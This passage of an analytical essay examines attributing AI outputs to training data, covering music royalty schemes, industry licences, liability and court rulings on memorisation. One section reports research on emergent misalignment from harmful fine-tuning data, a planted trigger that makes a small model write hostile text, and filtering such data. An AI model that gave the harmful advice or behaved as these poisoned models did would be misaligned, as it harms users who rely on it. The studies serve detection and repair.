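The share may also have little to do with copyright. McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, calls the idea of scoring influence "nonsensical" from a copyright standpoint, but adds that this may not matter. A training song can influence an output through a rhythm or style that nobody owns. Companies can pay for that kind of influence, but a high score isn't evidence of infringement.

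### Three proposals

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, model their scheme on Content ID, the YouTube system that finds copyrighted music in uploaded videos and passes the videos' revenue to the owners. An AI music platform would pool its revenue, record how much each generated piece earned, and divide those earnings among the training pieces that influenced it. The influence of training piece $m_i$ on a generated piece $\hat m$ is its leave-one-out effect on the log-probability:

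$$I_i = \log p(\hat m;\, S) - \log p(\hat m;\, S\setminus\{m_i\}) ,$$

where $S$ is the training set. The log-probability of a piece is the sum of the log-probabilities of its notes, so the influence on a passage is the sum of the influences on its notes. The platform could therefore also price a short excerpt that someone uses in a video.

The researchers tested this on two models that write music as sequences of notes. One was trained on 5,000 excerpts of piano performances, and the other was fine-tuned on 28,000 transcriptions of pop songs. They retrained the models on random subsets of the data and compared the results with estimates from two methods, TRAK and LoGRA. LoGRA did better, and its estimates had a correlation with the retraining results of 0.35 for the piano music and 0.41 for the pop songs. The researchers consider this reasonably high. But if the effects of individual pieces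 add together, a correlation of 0.41 means the estimates account for only about 17% of the variation in the true effects. Randomness between training runs may have lowered the figure somewhat.

Musical resemblance predicted the results of retraining far less well. On the pop songs, scores from three programs that measure similarity had correlations of 0.01 to 0.07 with those results. In a listening test with 20 generated pieces, people's similarity ratings broadly matched one program's scores, so better software for judging resemblance probably wouldn't help. Influence and resemblance agreed only on the few most influential pieces. The pieces with the most negative influence also sounded more like the output than average, so a scheme based on resemblance could pay for songs that made the output less likely. Deng, Jiang and colleagues also looked for "hidden influencers", pieces with high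 influence scores that sound nothing like the output. Retraining without them made a generated piece less likely than retraining without randomly chosen pieces did.

Wang, Deng and colleagues divide the money among copyright owners instead of songs. They measure what a group of owners $S$ contributes to an output $x$, made in response to a prompt $Q$, by comparing a model trained on the group's data with a baseline model that has none of the owners' data:

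$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x\mid Q)}{p_\varnothing(x\mid Q)}, \qquad \text{share}_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j} .$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of owner $i$, or zero if that value is negative. To test the scheme, the researchers took an image model that had never seen the work of four painters and fine-tuned it on different combinations of their paintings. The painter whose style an image resembled got the largest share, and when the researchers prompted the model for a blend of Van Gogh and Monet, the shares reflected both. These shares are more trustworthy than influence estimates because they come from actual retraining. But there were only four owners, and their paintings were added in a short final stage of training, where their effect was easy to see. The researchers expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, because a small owner's share would be tiny and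 noisy.

Another of their tests shows a problem with paying out fixed percentages. They asked a model trained on four brands' logos to generate logos for two other brands, Coca-Cola and DHL. The four owners' shares came out nearly equal, which the researchers present as sensible for an output that draws on none of them. But each owner would then get about a quarter of the fee for an image to which all four contributed almost nothing. Paying in proportion to $\phi_i$ itself, with the remainder going elsewhere, would avoid this.

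*GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, a position paper by Zhang presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the idea to all generative AI. In the main example, a user's activity brings in $10, a data provider has 20% influence on the output, and the provider receives $10 × 0.2 = $2. Zhang wants payments to grow with income from subscriptions and advertising, and outsiders to be able to verify them. Zhang also calls for research on methods that quickly find the most influential examples and follow influence through pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation, which implies that the tools needed to calculate the $2 payment don't exist yet.

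### The $2 payment with a realistic error

Zhang's example treats the 20% as exact. Suppose instead that providers' true shares average 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The estimates have the same average and spread, and their correlation with the true shares is 0.41, the best figure from the music tests. A provider whose estimated share is 20% then has an expected true share of

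$$10\% + 0.41 \times (20\% - 10\%) = 14.1\% ,$$

and the true share typically differs from this by about 9 percentage points. The best guess for the payment is $1.41, give or take 91 cents.

The same formula suggests that a cautious platform with weak estimates should pay everyone the average share plus a fraction of the difference between their estimated share and the average. That fraction should shrink as the estimates get worse. If the estimates have zero correlation with actual influence, per-output royalties become a flat payment, with everyone receiving an equal share.

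Supporters can answer that errors in single payments will cancel out over the millions of payments a music service will make, which is true if the errors are random. For a hypothetical provider whose true share is 20% of every $10 output, the next table compares independent random errors of 9 percentage points with a method that always overstates the share by 2 points.

| Outputs | Amount owed | Typical random error | Error from constant overstatement |
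|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $0.90 (45%) | $0.20 (10%) |
| 100 | $200 | $9 (4.5%) | $20 (10%) |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $90 (0.45%) | $2,000 (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | $2 million | $900 (0.045%) | $200,000 (10%) |

The random error is more than four times as large as the bias for one output but negligible for a million, while the bias is still 10%. This also supports Wang, Deng and colleagues' suggestion to calculate shares for a small random sample of transactions and scale up, because sampling adds only random error.

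Errors on different outputs are unlikely to be independent, though, because they come from the same model, the same training run and the same approximation. If $\sigma$ is the typical error on one output and $c$ is the correlation between the errors on any two outputs, the typical error in the average over $N$ outputs is

$$\sigma\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{N}} .$$

With $\sigma$ at 9 points and $c$ at only 0.05, the error in the average never falls below 2 points, however many songs people generate. This minimum matters much more for a single lyric. If the lyric's true share were one part in 100,000 and the error on one output were 100 times that, a correlation of 0.01 would leave the average payment wrong by about ten times the amount owed.

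Several known errors also skew the scores in the same direction for every output. Methods based on resemblance miss works that influenced an output without resembling it. Methods that scale all gradients to the same size favour short texts, and scores calculated separately for each copy of a famous song tend to add up to less than the song's full influence. Averaging over millions of outputs would make payments very consistent but would not correct these errors.

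Replacing negative scores with zero can turn random error into bias. Suppose a song has no influence on any output, and its estimated influence is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Removing the negative scores raises its average score to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, so it earns money indefinitely. In a catalogue of 1,000 songs where ten have a true influence of 5 units each, the rest have none, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the 990 songs without influence would collect about 395 units. The ten influential songs would get only 11% of the money. Averaging each song's scores over many outputs before removing the negatives reduces this bias. With 10,000 outputs influenced by the same ten songs, and independent errors, those songs' share would rise to about 93%.

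### Who can check the scores

A contract can make payments repeatable by naming one method of measuring influence and its settings. But the methods give different results, so each owner would push for the one that favours their catalogue. The scores would also change whenever the developer released a new version of the model, even if users kept asking for the same kinds of songs.

Songwriters can't check the scores without the training data and the model. Deng, Jiang and colleagues conclude that regulators can't enforce fair payment by examining outputs from outside, and should require companies to open up their models' training. Zhang proposes audits by public institutions and describes three ways of keeping the accounts: the AI company manages them alone, it shares databases with data providers, or all parties run the contracts jointly over a peer-to-peer network. These arrangements can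 verify that payments matched the scores, but not that the scores are correct, because a shared ledger records an incorrect score the same way it records a correct one.

The only direct way to check the influence scores is to retrain the model without the data in question. To limit the expense, a developer could train a small model with and without a whole catalogue, which an outside auditor would choose after the developer had submitted its scores. This would test the scoring method rather than the commercial model, but it would reveal whether the method consistently overpaid one kind of owner.

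### What companies and societies use

In September 2025, STIM licensed Songfox, a Stockholm company whose users generate songs with AI. Desmarais (2025) reports that Songfox would use technology from the company Sureel to trace outputs to the original works. CISAC's announcement, *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, promises "neutral, third-party attribution technology" and revenues that people can audit in real time.

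STIM itself is more careful, calling attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially asking for monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. It splits the money for training equally among all works in the licence. It plans to divide the money from generated songs according to attribution, but where attribution isn't reliable, it will go by how the service used the works in its training data. According to STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*, the licence so far covers only rights holders whom the society has specifically consulted, as a practical test.

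The claim to neutrality became harder to defend in June 2026, when Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that Sureel will keep operating as a separate platform for the whole industry. But one of the largest music owners would control a company whose scores could be used to divide money between Warner and its competitors. In July, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced that independent artists who distribute their music through Symphonic could also opt in.

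Canada's songwriters' society, SOCAN, chose a different supplier. In July 2026 it named Musical AI as an approved technology partner, and ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) says the company's reports on each generated track can feed into royalty calculations. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) indicates in its title that tracking will come before payment. Global News' *Fixing the mess of AI generated music* quotes Musical AI's claim to identify influences "down to precise percentage breakdowns", but the precision of a percentage is not evidence of its accuracy.

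Sony AI's *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* presents the company's research method, based on unlearning, as a way to find out which training data influenced a new song. Methods of this kind alter the trained model and observe what changes, so they examine the model and not just the sound of its output. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that when an AI company won't cooperate, the technology instead compares the generated music with existing songs. Complete Music Update also describes a fairly big gap between press coverage of the technology and what the research demonstrates.

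The large record companies have mostly made private deals. Warner settled its lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio and licensed both. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* describes licences between another company, Klay, and all three major labels, under which Klay trains only on licensed music. But according to NPR, Suno has acknowledged in court that its training data included essentially all music of reasonable quality on the open internet. An attribution system that covers only licensed catalogues could not divide the credit for a song from a model trained on that data.

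Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* separates companies that promise to track influence inside the model, including Sureel and Musical AI, from those that pay each owner according to how much they contributed to the dataset. The table uses that distinction.

| Scheme | Cause or resemblance | Published accuracy | How it sets payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIM with Sureel | Promises to trace influence | No figure in STIM's licence terms | Equal split for training, attribution for outputs, with a fallback |
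| SOCAN with Musical AI | Promises to trace influence | No error rate behind the promised percentages | Not settled; reports can feed into royalties |
| Sony's method | Cause with the developer's help, otherwise resemblance | Research results only | None yet |
| Warner's deals with Suno and Udio, Klay's with the three majors | Not disclosed | None | Formula not disclosed |
| LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide | Neither | Not needed | In proportion to each owner's part of the dataset |

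By late 2026, societies and companies had begun to produce attribution reports, but they hadn't published tests showing that the reports predict what retraining would do. In September, Venable still considered it an open question whether attribution could become reliable enough for the market to trust. Attribution for images is no further along. In *Content ARCs*, Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse note that several techniques measure visual correlation between an output and the training data, which doesn't establish a cause. The causal methods they examined don't scale to billions of images.

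### What the European Parliament was told

In a July 2025 briefing for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Brando argues that every output of a generative model depends on all the data that shaped the model, even if the system no longer has the data, but is pessimistic about attribution. The briefing compares the model to a rubber sheet stretched in many dimensions. Each training example pulls on the sheet slightly, and generating an output means picking a point on the finished sheet.

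Brando gives three reasons why nobody can trace an output back to particular works: training uses random batches, so the result depends on the path training took; each of the billions of parameters reflects many examples; and no part of the system assigns credit to its sources. Influence functions require strong assumptions and don't scale to modern models, membership inference can't measure the degree of influence, and tests that remove data afterwards take too much computation. Any payment scheme would have to rest on "aggregate estimates rather than direct proof".

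The briefing doesn't conclude that creators should go unpaid. It calls the lack of attribution a technical problem that research could solve in principle, and suggests exploring three kinds of payment:

- royalties from a common pool, based on which works are in the dataset
- payments weighted by contribution, using influence estimates
- public registries of data sources, with compensation for creators who opt in

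The claim of lasting dependence is right about the weights, but it needs qualifying for everything that would matter to a court or a songwriter. "Persistent" is a fair description of the training data's effect as a whole, but a poor one of what a song seen once contributes to one output. The rubber-sheet analogy leaves out time, and the briefing does not measure how a work's effect changes as training continues. Later experiments with planted texts found that even heavily repeated passages can disappear from a model's recall if they appear only early in training.

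Later work has also made part of Brando's verdict on attribution out of date. Researchers have run influence calculations on models with more than 100 billion weights, and for small fine-tuning runs they can now predict the effect of removing data almost exactly. But nobody has retrained a large commercial model to check the shares of influence calculated for single outputs. Brando's verdict therefore still holds for royalties, and it is a stronger objection to the briefing's own suggestion of payments weighted by contribution than to a common pool.

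### Simpler ways to pay

A one-off payment buys the right to train on a work. The largest example is the $1.5 billion settlement between authors and Anthropic over pirated books, which Deng, Jiang and colleagues describe as reportedly the largest payout in US copyright history. A flat licence charges a fixed fee per period or per model, and the parties renegotiate when it ends. A pooled levy takes a percentage of AI companies' revenue and shares it out by a simple rule.

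| Method | What the payer must know | Does income grow with AI revenue? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off payment | Which works are in the data | No | Creators carry the risk of selling too cheaply |
| Flat licence | Which works are in the data | Only when the parties renegotiate | Favours owners with bargaining power |
| Pooled levy | Revenue, plus a list of works or a proxy such as plays | Yes | Pays for works that contributed little |
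| Per-output royalty | Each work's influence on each output | Yes | Biased or uncheckable scores |

The usual case for royalties compares them with one-off payments. Deng, Jiang and colleagues argue that a single fee can't provide the recurring income that keeps people making music, and Zhang lists the view that one-time licensing is enough as one of the main objections to answer. But a pooled levy also provides recurring income that grows with the industry, and it needs no influence scores. Whether to link payments to revenue and whether to use attribution are separate decisions, and most of the benefits that supporters claim for per-output royalties come from the link to revenue.

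Governments and scholars have already proposed royalty pools. In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade suggested a mandatory payment for AI training, linked to revenue, according to Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*. Jacques and Flynn propose an AI-royalty fund in *Protecting Human Creativity in AI-Generated Music*. Wührl and colleagues note that blanket licences may meet some of creators' financial goals without detailed attribution. They add that creators also have non-financial goals, since a writer builds a reputation only if readers learn whose work they are using.

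Attribution could improve how the pool is divided. Paying every work the same amount rewards anyone who fills the dataset with thousands of worthless tracks, which AI makes cheap to produce. Dividing the pool by existing plays would keep out most of the filler, but it would reward musicians for being famous and pay nothing to an obscure one whose recordings contributed something rare to the model. These faults would justify using influence scores if the scores were good enough to identify the obscure musician, but the estimates are weakest for small sources.

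If royalties are meant to make up for income that creators lose to generated music, influence is the wrong thing to measure, however accurately it is measured. A composer of background music may lose most of their income to a model that their recordings barely influenced. Venable cites a projection that 24% of music creators' revenues could be at risk by 2028 if generated music replaces human work without adequate safeguards.

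Even with perfect scores, someone has to decide how many sources to pay. Deng, Jiang and colleagues simulated paying the $K$ most influential of 28,000 training pieces for each of 500 generated ones. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one recipient gets nearly everything. The third column of the table gives the coefficient expected if the $K$ pieces were chosen at random.

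| Pieces paid per output ($K$) | Equal split among the top $K$ | Equal split among $K$ random pieces | More money for higher ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

The researchers present $K$ as a setting that lets a platform choose between a concentrated economy and a more equal one. But most of the inequality in the equal-split column would come from chance, because with 500 outputs and one winner each, at least 27,500 of the 28,000 pieces must get nothing. The last column probably has the same problem, because that rule gives most of the money for each output to a few pieces. Over millions of outputs the luck would even out, and the simulation gives little idea of how much inequality would remain.

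Owners may also keep most of the money under any of these rules. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2025) analysed 73 public data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* and found that most of the value went to companies that gather data, while documented royalties to creators rounded to zero. A more accurate influence score for each song won't help a songwriter whose contract passes on almost none of the payment.

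### Whether payment should fall as traces fade

If royalties pay for a song's influence on a model's outputs, it seems natural for them to fall as that influence fades. If a developer keeps training its model on new music, removing an old song from the training data may eventually make no measurable difference to the outputs. Royalties for that song would then seem to have no basis.

Developers control how much the influence of training data fades, through the order of the data and the learning-rate schedule. If royalties depended on the influence still measurable after training, a developer could train on licensed songs early and finish with public-domain recordings of similar music. The later recordings would take over much of the licensed songs' measured influence, so the developer would owe less in royalties for a model that produces the style just as well.

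Defenders of the rule can say this outcome is correct. If free recordings could have taught the model everything the licensed ones did, the licensed ones were replaceable, and a lower price might be fair. But that argument is about what the songs were worth when the developer chose its data. It doesn't explain why two equally replaceable catalogues should earn different amounts because the model was trained on one in March and the other in June.

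Random shuffling would remove most of the developer's control. A contract could require the developer to mix all music, licensed or not, and spread it evenly over training. Each song's position would still depend on luck, but the effects would largely cancel out across a catalogue of 10,000 songs. Luck would still affect songwriters with only a few songs, unless they joined a society that pooled their payments.

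The STIM licence avoids much of the problem by paying for training and outputs separately. The payment for training is split equally, regardless of where a song appeared in training or how much of it the model kept. STIM's *License for AI services* also requires a new licence if the developer retrains the model or trains it further, so an update that weakens the traces of earlier songs leads to a new negotiation instead of a quiet reduction in payments. The payment for outputs could reasonably fall as a song's measured influence falls, provided the developer had no say in whose songs came last in training.

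## Responsibility for harmful outputs and for copies held in the weights

A wrong attribution score for one song does little harm in a royalty scheme if the errors even out over millions of outputs. But if a chatbot tells someone with diabetes to skip insulin doses, and that person is injured and wants to know whose data led to the advice, an average over many answers doesn't help, because the claim is about a single answer. Other duties depend on what the weights contain, so a court may order a company to stop storing a song whether or not the song influenced anything else the model writes.

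### Tracing bad behaviour to fine-tuning data

Most experiments on harmful behaviour use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers know which examples are bad, so they can check whether an attribution method finds them.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was sound, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic. Another model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for traits such as evil.

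An ordinary influence function takes one harmful answer as its query, which can lead to irrelevant matches. One answer about violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, and the method linked it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence replaces the loss on that answer with a measure of the trait itself. Earlier work had found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil. If $a(q)$ is the activity at one layer while the model processes the query, and $v$ is the direction for the trait, the score of training example $z$ is

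$$-\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z) .$$

With the minus sign, which the paper leaves out, a high score predicts that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the trait.

Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixed dataset. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the direction $v$ took 57 seconds instead of 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, but it sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data. Half of each dataset was bad, which made the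 searches easier in one respect, since a random guess would be right half the time.

The researchers also tried OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the shortcut rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but raised the evil score only to 0.8, avoiding about five sixths of the increase. Some of that improvement may come from training on less data, and all these evil scores are very low on a 100-point scale.

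In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which training examples matter most when all of them are bad. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and ran similar tests with advice about cars and education. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model judge the answers. Training on the career advice raised the share of harmful answers from less than 5% to about 45%. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, repeating each test 12 times with different starting values and data orders.

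Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores clearly help identify which data affects the rate, but deleting that data came nowhere near eliminating the problem.

The likely reason is that the remaining examples make up for the missing ones, as with the three documents about the bridge. Training on a random 5% of the advice (295 examples) produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it, and removing a fifth leaves 4,720 examples, enough for 16 such sets. Training on 1% of the advice produced much less, but that run lasted only about four steps. When the researchers repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment and the least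 influential 1% produced hardly any.

Fixing such a model by deleting training data would therefore require finding nearly all the bad advice. In a dataset that was half good and half bad, influence scores ranked a random bad example above a random good one 92% of the time. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, did so 99.98% of the time. Classifying the text was thus a better way to find the bad advice than tracing its effects on the model, although filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

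### Why a planted cause is easier to find

Kowal and colleagues also planted a fault in a tiny story-writing model, with 33 million weights, by fine-tuning it to produce hostile text whenever a prompt contained a certain tag and to behave normally otherwise. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training, on clean and planted data, and picked out the new ones. They then ranked the training examples by these features, without using knowledge of the tag or the hostile text. The ranking scored up to 0.946 on a measure of precision and recall, where 1 means that every planted example ranks above every ordinary one. They tested only detection and did not retrain the model without the planted examples.

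Planted examples share a tag that nothing else in the data has, and they all push the weights in a similar direction. No other text teaches the same response to the tag, so removing the planted examples should remove the behaviour.

A diffuse cause is harder to remove even with perfect scores. Suppose the examples' effects add up, with an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s$, roughly following a normal distribution. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with the true effects, deleting the top-scoring fifth removes about

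$$0.2\left(1 + 1.4\,\rho\,\frac{s}{\mu}\right)$$

of the total effect. If all examples contribute equally, $s$ is zero and the deletion removes a fifth, however good the scores are. If $s$ is half of $\mu$, perfect scores remove 34%, and scores with a correlation of 0.41, the best result in the music tests, remove 26%. But if 1% of the examples carry the whole effect and the scores put them anywhere in the top fifth, the deletion removes all of it. Redundancy makes the diffuse case worse still, because removing a third of the cause may leave the behaviour unchanged.

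Sometimes the cause lies outside the parts of the data that look harmful. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on synthetic records of an AI agent using software tools, which were generated with instructions to include adversarial actions. Filtering out the harmful actions did not remove the misalignment, which suggests that the tendency had spread through the rest of the records. It may lie in the choice of words or in the order of the tool calls, but the experiments don't establish which. In a similar result, lists of numbers passed on a teacher model's preference for cats.

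Filtering ordinary data before fine-tuning has also given only partial results. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a model to predict which bad behaviours a dataset will cause, then removes the examples that show them. On conversations from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset, this often reduced the misalignment that training added. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.13 after training on the unfiltered data, 0.09 after training on the filtered data and 0.21 after training on a random half of the data. The amount of data alone can therefore change the result by more than the filter did. The filter's improvement appeared only in the longest audits, which had 30 turns of conversation.

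*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines the first stage of training, where the suspected cause of harmful outputs is the way people write about AI. When examples of well-behaved AI were added to the training data, filtering out other text about AI brought only marginal gains, which largely disappeared after post-training. The paper concludes that such small gains don't justify the work of filtering or the risk of losing useful data.

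### Repairing a model, auditing a developer and suing a supplier

A developer that only wants to repair its model can act on weak evidence. If half the examples it flags are harmless, it loses some useful data, and it can retrain the model to check whether the problem has gone. It can also rewrite the flagged examples. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, rewriting changed the model's behaviour where deletion had no reliable effect. Rewriting the examples with the most favourable scores often caused a large early change that shrank as fine-tuning continued, while the effect of rewriting those with the least favourable scores could keep growing.

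A regulator is usually more interested in the developer's conduct, such as which checks it ran, what they flagged and what it did next. Logs can show this even if nobody knows what caused a particular answer. The regulator could use influence scores to find suspicious data, but the developer should have to fix its attribution method and settings in advance, because methods disagree and one may happen to clear it. The regulator could also test the developer's search by planting known bad examples in a small model's training data and counting how many the developer finds. Finding them wouldn't establish that the search could detect a cause spread across many examples.

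A claimant suing a data supplier must connect the supplier's data to the harm and, in many legal systems, show that the supplier was careless. Influence scores are poor evidence of carelessness because the supplier could hardly have predicted them. In the bad-advice experiments, the scores had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model with different random seeds. Between different models, correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for the other subjects, so the examples that do most harm in one model may do little in another.

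If a supplier's contract promised that its data contained no malware or dangerous medical advice, the developer can prove a breach by finding some in the delivered files. The data's influence on the model would matter only if the two sides then disputed how much damage the breach had caused.

### How likely it is that the data caused one answer

Civil courts in many countries ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Retraining gives rates of harmful answers, and epidemiologists have a standard way of turning rates into the chance that an exposure caused one particular case. If $r_1$ is the rate with the data and $r_0$ the rate without them, the chance that the data caused a given harmful answer is

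$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1} .$$

This assumes the data never prevented a harmful answer the model would otherwise have given. If the data sometimes did, the true chance is higher. The next table applies the formula to the career advice tested by Paulo and colleagues, using the rate before fine-tuning as a substitute for the rate of a model trained without any of the bad advice.

| Data removed | Harmful answers with the data | Harmful answers without the data | Chance that the data caused a given harmful answer |
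|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the advice | 45% | 45% | About 0% |
| The most influential fifth | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| All of the advice | 45% | Under 5% | Over 89% |

A claim against someone who supplied the whole dataset could succeed on these figures. But if five companies had each supplied a random fifth, each could correctly argue that the model would have been just as harmful without its data. Courts have faced this problem before, such as when two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house, and some treat both fires as causes. Courts could do the same with training data, but that is a legal decision about what counts as a cause, and a better influence score wouldn't settle it.

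The 11% case also shows why assigning blame requires more certainty than setting compensation. Suppose 1,000 people suffer equal harm from such answers, and the supplier of the most influential fifth of the training data pays 11% of each person's loss. If the estimate is right, the total payment is about right, because the supplier's data caused about 110 of the answers. But each individual payment is wrong, because the supplier owed about 110 people their full loss and the rest nothing. An insurance fund could accept those errors, but a court deciding whether the supplier injured a particular patient would be wrong about 89% of the time if it said yes.

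These estimates come from repeatedly retraining a model with 7 billion weights. For a commercial model, a court would usually have only influence scores for one output, and no one would know how inaccurate those scores were without retraining the model.

### Responsibility without tracing

A developer can be responsible for an output even if nobody knows which data caused it. In Getty Images' British case against Stability AI, some versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produced pictures with Getty's watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that the judge found trade mark infringement in limited circumstances. She held Stability responsible, not the user who typed the prompt, because the company had ultimate control over the training datasets. Getty did not have to identify which photographs had led to the watermark.

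A Munich court reached a similar result in GEMA's case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI argued that users alone were responsible for what they got the model to write, and the court rejected this because OpenAI had developed and provided the models. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright.

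The proof in such cases is the output and evidence of who built and offered the model. This puts the burden on the company that chose the data, could have tested the model before release and can still change it. If the company thinks a supplier is to blame, it can pursue the supplier, and it has far better access to the evidence than an injured user.

### Two courts on whether a model holds copies

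In the Munich case, the court also ruled on the weights. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* describes GEMA's argument that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word.

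On 11 November 2025 the court agreed, finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and that such memorisation is a reproduction under copyright law, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court treated writing the lyrics out for a user as a further reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). German law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that this exception covered assembling the training data, but not training that put the lyrics themselves into the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The ruling isn't final, and the case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

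A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (High Court of Justice, 2025) that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It continued with a claim under rules against importing and dealing in an "infringing copy" of a work. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that it still had to contain a copy of the work (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). She found that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*), and called it irrelevant that Stability had copied the photographs while developing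 the model.

The two courts answered different legal questions on different evidence. GEMA had outputs that closely matched particular lyrics. Getty mainly argued that the model became an infringing copy as soon as Stability made it, whatever the weights held. Both rulings are therefore compatible with the experiments on memorisation, and neither supports a general rule that models do or don't contain their training data.

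The disagreement became more direct in July 2026, when the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court heard research on extracting training data and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. The court found infringement in the training, the memorisation, the offering of the model to the public and the outputs. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages.

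In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the Munich court, in its earlier ruling, mistook a side effect of training for copying, stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the exception for data mining. This is a serious objection to the legal result, because a developer that tries to avoid memorisation may still end up with some. But the developer's intent doesn't affect whether the weights contain the text.

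A defendant might also argue that the text comes from the user's prompt, but a short prompt contains too little information to account for a long lyric. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token request can carry at most about 166 bits, while a 300-token lyric takes a few thousand to specify. The rest must come from the model, and if the lyric is long and distinctive, the model's general knowledge of the language is unlikely to supply it.

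Getty's appeal could make the contents of a model's weights irrelevant to whether the model is an infringing copy in Britain. Tobitt (2025) reports that in December 2025 Getty got permission to argue that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. The judge who granted permission noted "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, announced the hearing at the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty's reading prevailed, a claimant would need to prove only that the developer made the model by copying the work. A model that no longer retained any trace of a photograph could then still be an infringing copy of it.

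### Personal data in a model

Whether a model stores its training data also matters in data protection law when that data is personal. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. According to the Opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it and the chance of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

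This standard, like the definition of forgetting relative to an attack, depends on how good the attack is. It also covers more than copied text, so a test for exact wording isn't enough. Testing the models that Wei and colleagues trained on reworded biographies would require other kinds of questions.

Suppose a model produces a given text about once in 100,000 attempts, roughly the rate for the easiest text that Hayes and colleagues identified. Someone who already has a lyric can automate the attempts and search the outputs for a match. This is harder for an attacker looking for a stranger's address, because nothing marks the correct address among 100,000 outputs. The same rate could therefore matter for copyright but not for privacy, unless the attacker can check the answer some other way.

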